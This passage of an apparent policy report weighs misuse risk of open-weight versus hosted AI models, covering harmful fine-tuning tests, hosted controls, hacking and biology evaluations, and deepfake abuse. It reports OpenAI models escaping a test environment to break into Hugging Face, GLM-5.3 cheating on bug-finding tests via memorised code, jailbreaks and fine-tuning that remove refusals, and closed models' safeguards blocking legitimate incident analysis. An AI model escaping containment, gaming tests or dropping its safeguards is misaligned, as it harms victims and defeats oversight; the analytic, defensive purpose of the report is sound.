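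Whichever method a developer uses, testing a model as released reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses before publishing it in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

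Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

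They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi line and Qwen. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity it never beat o3, and without hints it failed every exercise in a simulated computer network. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss.

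This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, but it could still have underestimated the danger. The training sets were small and the tools simple. The researchers also didn't try teaching the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, an obvious step for an attacker. An attacker could also keep trying. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. That many failed attempts might alert the owner of a live website, but nobody would notice them if the attacker was searching downloaded code for flaws.

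The comparison with other open models probably underestimated them, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune them for harm, and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Considering only what each release adds can also let danger build up gradually. If ten developers in turn publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it changed little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

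A passing result also goes out of date, while the weights stay in circulation. Attackers in 2027 will have better training methods and data than OpenAI had in 2025, and they can apply them to the same weights. A developer would also learn little about a new model by comparing it with o3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models this July.

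Casper and colleagues surveyed leading open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Cost may be one reason, since a university that publishes a small model can't afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars. It could still run a cheaper set of attacks, like those Hossain and colleagues used in TamperBench. Neither kind of test has to cover everything, but a developer whose model will run companions and fan characters should also check how tampering changes its answers about self-harm. OpenAI's study covered biology and hacking but not self-harm.

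### What durable protection costs honest builders

The potter wouldn't notice a difference if a developer filtered out virology. TAR would affect her more, because it also lowered the model's general knowledge. Filtering would disadvantage a smaller group of users, such as veterinary laboratories that want a private assistant to help interpret virus tests.

If the filter is durable, the laboratory can't easily undo it either, because fine-tuning the knowledge back in would take the same kind of data and effort that the developer hoped would stop an attacker. The laboratory could more easily supply papers along with its questions, and the experiment with abstracts suggests that this works for simple factual questions. But if the developer adds circuit breaking to stop attackers from doing the same, the laboratory loses that option too.

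It could instead apply to use a complete version that the developer hosts. It would then have to send its data to an outside company and pass that company's checks, which is easier for a university hospital than for a practice with four employees. Alternatively, the developer could give approved laboratories the missing module as a file to run everything themselves, but a single leak would make the module permanently available to everyone.

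For pandemic viruses, this loss seems acceptable, since few small businesses need the most dangerous knowledge and one misuse could kill millions of people. The case for filtering out cybersecurity knowledge is much weaker. A freelancer who checks small web shops for security flaws needs to think like an attacker every day, and so do many ordinary programmers. If only one developer filtered out that knowledge, criminals could download a different model, while a freelancer using the filtered one would protect customers less well.

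## How hosted services control customised models, and what customers give up

A closed model stays on the provider's computers even after a customer fine-tunes it, so the provider can check each stage of the work, from the customer's account to the finished assistant's conversations.

Suppose a musician wants a character that writes to fans the way he does. He fine-tunes OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 on 500 of his old messages, adds a page of instructions and puts the character on his website.

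### From the training file to a suspended account

The musician can do this only if he is already a customer. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it also turned away those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Providers apply stricter account checks to their riskiest models. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than its public counterpart Fable 5, only to approved organisations. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify ordinary customers' nationality in real time.

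Next, the musician uploads his messages. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, screens training data automatically. If it finds harmful content above a set level of severity, the training job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories of harmful content it found, such as self-harm or violence, and doesn't charge for the job.

After training, the provider tests the new model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, advice on illegal acts, sexual content involving minors and encouragement of self-harm. If the model falls below the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. None of the 13 covers manipulation, so a character that pressed lonely fans to buy merchandise might pass.

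OpenAI also limits what the musician's instructions can do. It trains its models to follow a published rulebook, the Model Spec, which ranks the company's rules above a builder's instructions and a builder's instructions above a user's. If he writes "never refuse a fan anything", the character should still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

Once fans start writing, separate filters may check the conversation. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers while the model is running. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

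Providers also look for patterns over time. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to the model. A single fan could get the musician's character shut down for everyone. To avoid this, the musician can attach a scrambled identifier to each request showing which fan sent it, so that OpenAI can block only the fan responsible. He then has to stop that fan from opening another account, and OpenAI currently can't unblock an identifier that it blocked by mistake.

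These blocks currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they wouldn't catch a teenager asking the character about extreme dieting. OpenAI introduced the process with GPT-5, so a character built on the older GPT-4.1 may get less monitoring.

| Control on a closed service | What remains once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|
| Account checks | A download site can ask for a name or a signed licence, but people can pass copies on |
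| Limits on the builder's instructions | The model's training comes with the weights, and further training can undo it |
| Screening of training data | Nothing |
| Tests of the fine-tuned model | Only tests that the builder chooses to run |
| Filters on requests and answers | The builder can install a filter and can also switch it off |
| Monitoring across conversations | Only logs that the builder keeps |
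| Suspension | Nothing for the model itself; shops, banks and email services can still close accounts |

The table describes a builder who runs the model himself, not one who rents it from a hosting company.

### Where the controls fall short

Fine-tuning can make closed models less safe too, so Stanford HAI (2024) placed closed models that allow it much closer to open models in risk. One protection is to offer fine-tuning only on less capable models. In November 2025, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model. OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1 and a few smaller models, while Google's options included the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

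Screening the training file can miss examples that are harmful only by implication. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, propose an auditing agent, an AI system that examines the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the job a risk score. They tested it on eight kinds of attack and showed that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before anyone uses the model. Because such an agent can choose its questions after reading the data, it might have caught the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, which passed the standard questions used for every model.

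Honest customers can also fail the checks. One customer wrote in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed but later failed with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training data without explaining why. These are the customers' own accounts, but inconsistent results are a known problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models to measure how much safety scores depend on minor details such as the random seed. A provider could reduce wrongful blocks by repeating tests with borderline results. Explaining each rejection in detail would help honest customers, but it would also show attackers how to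 get a harmful file through.

### When a model is withdrawn

Customers of a closed service can lose their model through no fault of their own. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

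The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow finding like this shouldn't lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

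Most small businesses probably lost little, since Anthropic's other models kept working and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The legal precedent may matter more. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software wasn't one. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If the government's reading stands, a firm with one foreign employee could lose access to a hosted model overnight. A government couldn't switch off the copies of an open-weight model that people already had, though it could forbid their use.

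Small customers face a more ordinary risk when a provider retires a product. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI shuts down the base models. GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January, so a version that the musician trained on the last permitted day would run for eight days. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the GPT-4.1 shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead.

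OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but its fine-tuning guide lists only GPT-4.1 models. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer says they use a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because instructions and uploaded documents didn't produce a consistent personality. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, asks whether the money spent on training will be wasted. Much of it probably will be, because the customer can't move the trained model to another service. Newer models may follow instructions well enough that some customers don't need fine-tuning, but customers will have to rebuild and test their assistants to find out.

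A different host may offer more time. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of the older GPT-4o for existing customers and let others join until the end of March 2026, though someone who discovers the problem in October would be too late to join.

The musician still has his 500 messages and could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model, but then nobody would run the 13-category test on his character unless he did it himself. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative can move risky activity to places where nobody monitors it. His argument concerns restrictions on open-weight models, but it also applies when a provider stops offering hosted fine-tuning. The provider removes one way of misusing its own model but may send some customers, it is unknown how many, to a less supervised model.

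### When safeguards block legitimate work

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The company's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because these contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. With AI, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't have to send the stolen passwords and other credentials in the log outside the company.

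*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Zuckerberg's essay cites the case as an example of open models patching vulnerabilities, but the July disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack.

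Hugging Face benefits commercially from open-weight models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but its conclusion is modest. It advises defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and says the case isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

A filter often can't tell a defender from an attacker because both may send the same text. Providers therefore have to decide how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Anthropic blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added in June flags routine programming work even more often.

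A made-up example shows how quickly the cost can rise. Suppose a service receives a million security questions, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Its filter catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others:

share of blocked requests that are harmful = 990 ÷ (990 + 19,980) = 4.7%

If the provider widens the margin so that the filter catches 99.9% of the attackers' requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, the filter stops nine more harmful requests and almost 30,000 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine could shut down a power grid, but not if they could only deface a potter's website.

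Approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, would avoid some of this. OpenAI has a special access programme for the life sciences. But a freelancer who checks small web shops is less likely to qualify than a bank, and may not think to apply until a client has been hacked. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company could get around the refusals if the host doesn't apply similar filters, but the freelancer would still have to send the client's credentials to an outside company.

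### What a private mode takes away

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get around its safeguards. It admits that this harms its relations with customers.

In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its general assistant in which the company can't read conversations and doesn't save them. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that a similar mode promised for Muse, Meta's personal agent, had still not arrived in late September, and that Meta could use Muse conversations for training unless the user opted out.

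Incognito Chat still runs on Meta's servers. It uses what Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* calls a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the computer's owner. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks cryptographic evidence of which software is running in that environment. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the design when Meta was preparing to use it for WhatsApp message summaries. Outsiders still can't verify everything, and even the essay *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, which praises the system, calls its transparency partial.

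Some safeguards work without a human reader. ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* reports that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the assistant would still refuse or redirect problematic questions. NCC Group's review of the summary system also covered an "Output Guard", a language model that apparently checks answers inside the sealed area. Meta could run similar filters on conversations.

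But in a private mode, staff can't read a suspicious conversation, learn about a new method of misuse from it or notice that someone has spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions. In his essay, Zuckerberg asks AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but Meta would have little information to hand over about someone who did so in a private mode.

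The developer of a private hosted model therefore can't see how people use it, just as with a downloaded model. But the developer still has the weights, so users can't fine-tune away the refusals, and if an outside researcher reports a weakness, Meta can improve the filter for everyone.

The sealed system could also report less than a full conversation. For example, it could send Meta only the number of times an account triggers a filter, which would make suspension possible again. This would work only if Meta could link private conversations to accounts, which the current system's anonymous routing makes difficult. Someone writing a novel about poisoning who triggered the filter ten times also could not show Meta the context without sharing the conversation.

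Another option is to run a small classifier on the user's phone before the message is encrypted. If a teenager asked about self-harm, it could show a helpline number without telling anyone else. It would do less against a determined attacker, who controls the phone and might alter the app. If the phone reported the attacker, the mode would no longer be fully private. Apple still offers a feature that warns children about nude images on their devices, but after protests it dropped a plan to have phones check photos against known child abuse images and report matches.

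Hardware checks might eventually apply to downloaded models too. Gomes proposes chips that can prove what they are running and that limit large jobs without that proof. He acknowledges that it would be hard to cover older hardware and protect civil liberties. A small model on a computer the potter already owns would probably not be affected by these limits.

A private mode suits a person's own assistant better than a character offered to strangers. If the musician's character ran in a private mode and encouraged a fan to skip meals, neither he nor the provider would know unless the fan, or perhaps a parent, shared the conversation.

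## Misuse at scale, and how much open weights add to it

Once a model is on someone's own computer, nobody else can filter its answers or close an account. That makes misuse easier to hide, but it adds to the total harm only if people couldn't have done the same thing some other way. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing models, the web and other tools:

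marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $1 million in damage counts as $100,000.

In an example with invented numbers, criminals try to break into small web shops 100,000 times a year, and each successful break-in costs the owner $5,000. A developer then publishes an open-weight model that lets 3% of attempts succeed, so the damage is $15 million a year. If criminals would otherwise have had only older tools that work 1% of the time, they would have done $5 million of damage, so the marginal risk of the release is $10 million. But if they already had another open-weight model that works 2.8% of the time, they would have done $14 million of damage anyway, and the release adds only $1 million.

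Shop owners can use the new model too. Suppose they find and fix enough flaws with it to cut the criminals' success rate from 3% to 2.7%. The damage with the release is then $13.5 million, which is still $8.5 million more than with the older tools but $500,000 less than with the rival model.

The answer also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency with its own hackers may gain almost nothing from a model that would let a teenager attack a company for the first time. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so assessing only the latest one would leave out the $9 million the rival model had already added.

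### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse, compared with both closed models and older tools.
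5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that most had skipped some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a model could write a convincing scam email, but not whether scammers already had enough convincing emails. In their own assessments, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for sexual images of people who hadn't consented. Their judgement about images still looks right, but models have become far better at hacking since then.

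### Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed, studied one dark-web forum in autumn 2023 where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and concluded that 2,978 broke UK law. The IWF also found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

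These figures include only what the analysts found, so the true totals are higher by an unknown amount. Bengio and colleagues say that this kind of abuse is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

Open image models have played a large part in this. When Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the filter for sexual images was separate software that users could switch off. People soon fine-tuned the model on pornography, and some on images of abuse. The IWF noted in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2025 its analysts said the most realistic videos appeared to come from freely available models fine-tuned on real abuse material, so children who had already been abused were being harmed again.

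The best count for adults comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for image models, each made to produce pictures of an identifiable person. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and people with small social media followings were targeted as well as celebrities. Many of the add-ons were meant for making sexual images. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per add-on. Most are low-rank adapters, like those that many small builders train.

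Before these models existed, faking a nude photograph with editing software took skill and time for each picture. Hosted image generators usually refuse such requests and can ban the people who make them. Defences against the downloaded files are weak. Civitai, the main site for sharing these add-ons, banned models of real people in May 2025, and two months later 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Bans on "nudification" apps can be enforced against a company that takes payments, but not against a file on somebody's hard disk. This is strong evidence of a large marginal risk.

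But keeping a model closed doesn't prevent such abuse if the company running it has poor safeguards. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in AI, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in revealing clothes, so many may have been legal. Grok did so much damage so quickly because it was free, needed no installation and was available beside every photograph on the network. X then restricted the feature for everyone, which Stability AI cannot do for Stable Diffusion.

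How much a new open model adds to the abuse depends on what existing models can already do. One that makes still images no better than current models do would probably add little, but one that makes long, realistic video on an ordinary computer could add a great deal, judging by the jump from 13 videos to 3,440.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for someone like a data analyst with no security training, and eight would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. AISI looked for older closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

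GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI estimates from this that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

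Open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a criminal could run about 45 tasks with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The lower price matters most to attackers who try thousands of small targets and expect to fail at most of them.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because no defender fights back, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it used only a few networks. On the other hand, it didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, as a determined attacker would.

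The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which put the model's ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

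This may explain why GLM-5.2 attempted every hacking and biology task set by the nonprofit SaferAI, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same article says the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A model that relies on malicious wording to detect misuse will miss an attacker who describes the job neutrally.

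The two governments' institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on 20 flaws on average.

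However, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone gave it access. A dental practice or a pottery studio is more likely than a bank to have systems like that.

| Model | Score on exploit-building test | Average progress in the 32-step attack |
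|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24.4% | Step 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32.2% | Step 17 |
| Leading US models (closed) | 76.2% | Step 28.5 |

The exploit scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking questions, so Kimi K3 did not learn those skills. If so, safeguards on a closed model can also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open models. But a developer can get around this by training its model on hacking directly.

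### GLM-5.3 and the argument over it

Z.ai did that with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards. According to Z.ai's results, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but behind it at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

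Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, the model had to find bugs planted in public code. It relied partly on memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so such tests can overstate its skill.

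Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI still puts GLM-5.3 behind the best closed models by 6 to 7 months. The danger can grow even if that lag stays much the same, because open and closed models both keep improving. A small business has to withstand attacks that use whatever models criminals can download today, however much better the closed models are.

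Anthropic published the most critical assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked on Claude. They concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

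Irregular also saw no refusals, so Anthropic's rivalry with Z.ai is a weak objection. A better one is that stronger refusals would have made only a limited difference. They would have stopped casual users and people renting the model from Z.ai, but anyone with the weights and some skill could have trained the refusals away. Most of the marginal risk therefore comes from publishing the weights of a model with this ability, whatever its refusals at release.

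Epoch AI tested this ability on Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for security fixes before the finished updates reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, with about $1,000 of computing. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that a similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, and that Mozilla closed a flaw all the attacks had relied on after Epoch reported it.

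Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, has argued that fears about open models were exaggerated. Early in October he wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little sign that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who hadn't expected it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step of an attack. Someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page that contains it.

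Open weights alone do not account for the October wave. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that researchers had used models from OpenAI and Google to find two of the most serious flaws, both in the programming language PHP.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep capable models from malicious people, who can get comparable ones elsewhere (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). His argument works well for an American model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but it doesn't apply to Mythos 5, because nobody can yet download anything as good.

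### What defenders gain, and how much time they have

Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in described in the previous section. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 rated critical or high, and it offers free scans to people who maintain open-source software, according to Axios. Open models also help academics who study attacks. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that companies give special access much more readily to people who study defence than to these academics.

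Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't (both quoted in The Next Web). Both may be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency. The potter has nobody like that, and she gains from open models only if the makers of her shop software find the flaws before attackers do and she installs the fixes.

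The lag between closed and open models gives those software makers time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 made strong exploit-building capabilities available to everyone else within about five months, which was long enough for large companies to fix many flaws.

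### Misuse of closed models

Criminals and spies also misuse closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai has found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around safeguards on many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who can get around a closed model's safeguards has a better hacking tool than any open model, so estimates of the marginal risk of open weights have to account for such people.

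The cases involving open models are harder to interpret. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the description alone doesn't show that open weights made the attack possible.

Public cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic could describe the spying campaign because the attackers' requests went through its servers, and it could then close their accounts. Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. A victim may never learn whether an attacker used a model, or which one. The small number of documented attacks with open models is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

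### What is known about biology

Researchers have measured what information about biological weapons models can provide and which requests they answer, but have to infer most other aspects of the risk.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was more willing than the American models it tested to answer sensitive biology questions, and answered in more detail. But CAISI scored the answers on compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would count as dangerous. SaferAI also tested ability and placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks.

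To turn an AI model's answers into a weapon, a novice would have to tell good advice from bad, obtain materials, and carry out delicate laboratory work that often fails even for professionals. The best evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. A random half could use leading AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

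This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But CAISI rates GLM-5.2's general ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so people can now download a model that is probably better than those the volunteers used. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models give such help.

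The marginal risk could also be too small to measure and still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a release added one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered outbreak that kills a million people. This would cause an expected ten extra deaths a year, yet no trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect the change, and decades might pass without an incident. Disagreements about open models and biology are often about a number like this, which nobody has measured.

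For the same reason, a developer can't wait for a track record to test its estimate. It might do so with web-shop break-ins, because thousands of small attacks a year would soon show whether the estimate was wrong. Better trials could narrow the range. A trial that gives novices an open-weight model without its safeguards should also include a group using a closed model with its usual safeguards. Comparing these groups would measure what open weights add, which comparing AI with the internet doesn't.

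### What changes when copies spread

Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and published the altered copy, others can download it without knowing how to fine-tune a model. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered model cost about $136 in computing. If 10,000 people downloaded the result, that would be just over a cent each. Measures of tamper resistance reflect the work the first attacker must do, so they overstate the difficulty for people who download the altered copy.

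People share jailbreaks for closed models in the same way, but the company can block a published jailbreak for all its users at once. An altered open model keeps working, even if its developer releases a safer version.

Nobody can count the copies either. A download counter covers one site, and people also pass files on privately. Somebody might try a downloaded model and delete it the same afternoon, or use it to run an app with a million users. The 15 million downloads in *Deepfakes on Demand* are therefore a poor measure of how many images people made or how many women they hurt.

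This makes a wrong estimate of marginal risk much more expensive for an open model. In the web shop example, a developer might expect its model to add no harm when it really adds $10 million a year. If the model is closed and the developer notices after a month, it can withdraw the model after about $830,000 in damage. If the weights are public, the damage continues at the same rate until the shops fix their flaws or the criminals find something better.

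## Platforms where users make AI characters: what goes wrong and which controls exist

The best-known failures of AI characters happened on hosted platforms, where the company could have filtered replies or deleted a character for everyone. The failures came from how users customised characters and how companies ran the service.

### How a character platform works

Users build a character mostly by filling in a form. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) covers the character's name, personality, instructions, background knowledge, welcome message and example replies. The user could keep the character private, share it with friends or let anyone on Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp talk to it.

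Public characters go into a catalogue that other users can browse. Character.AI, the best-known platform, hosts tens of millions of them, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can look through that many, so most people see the ones the platform shows first.

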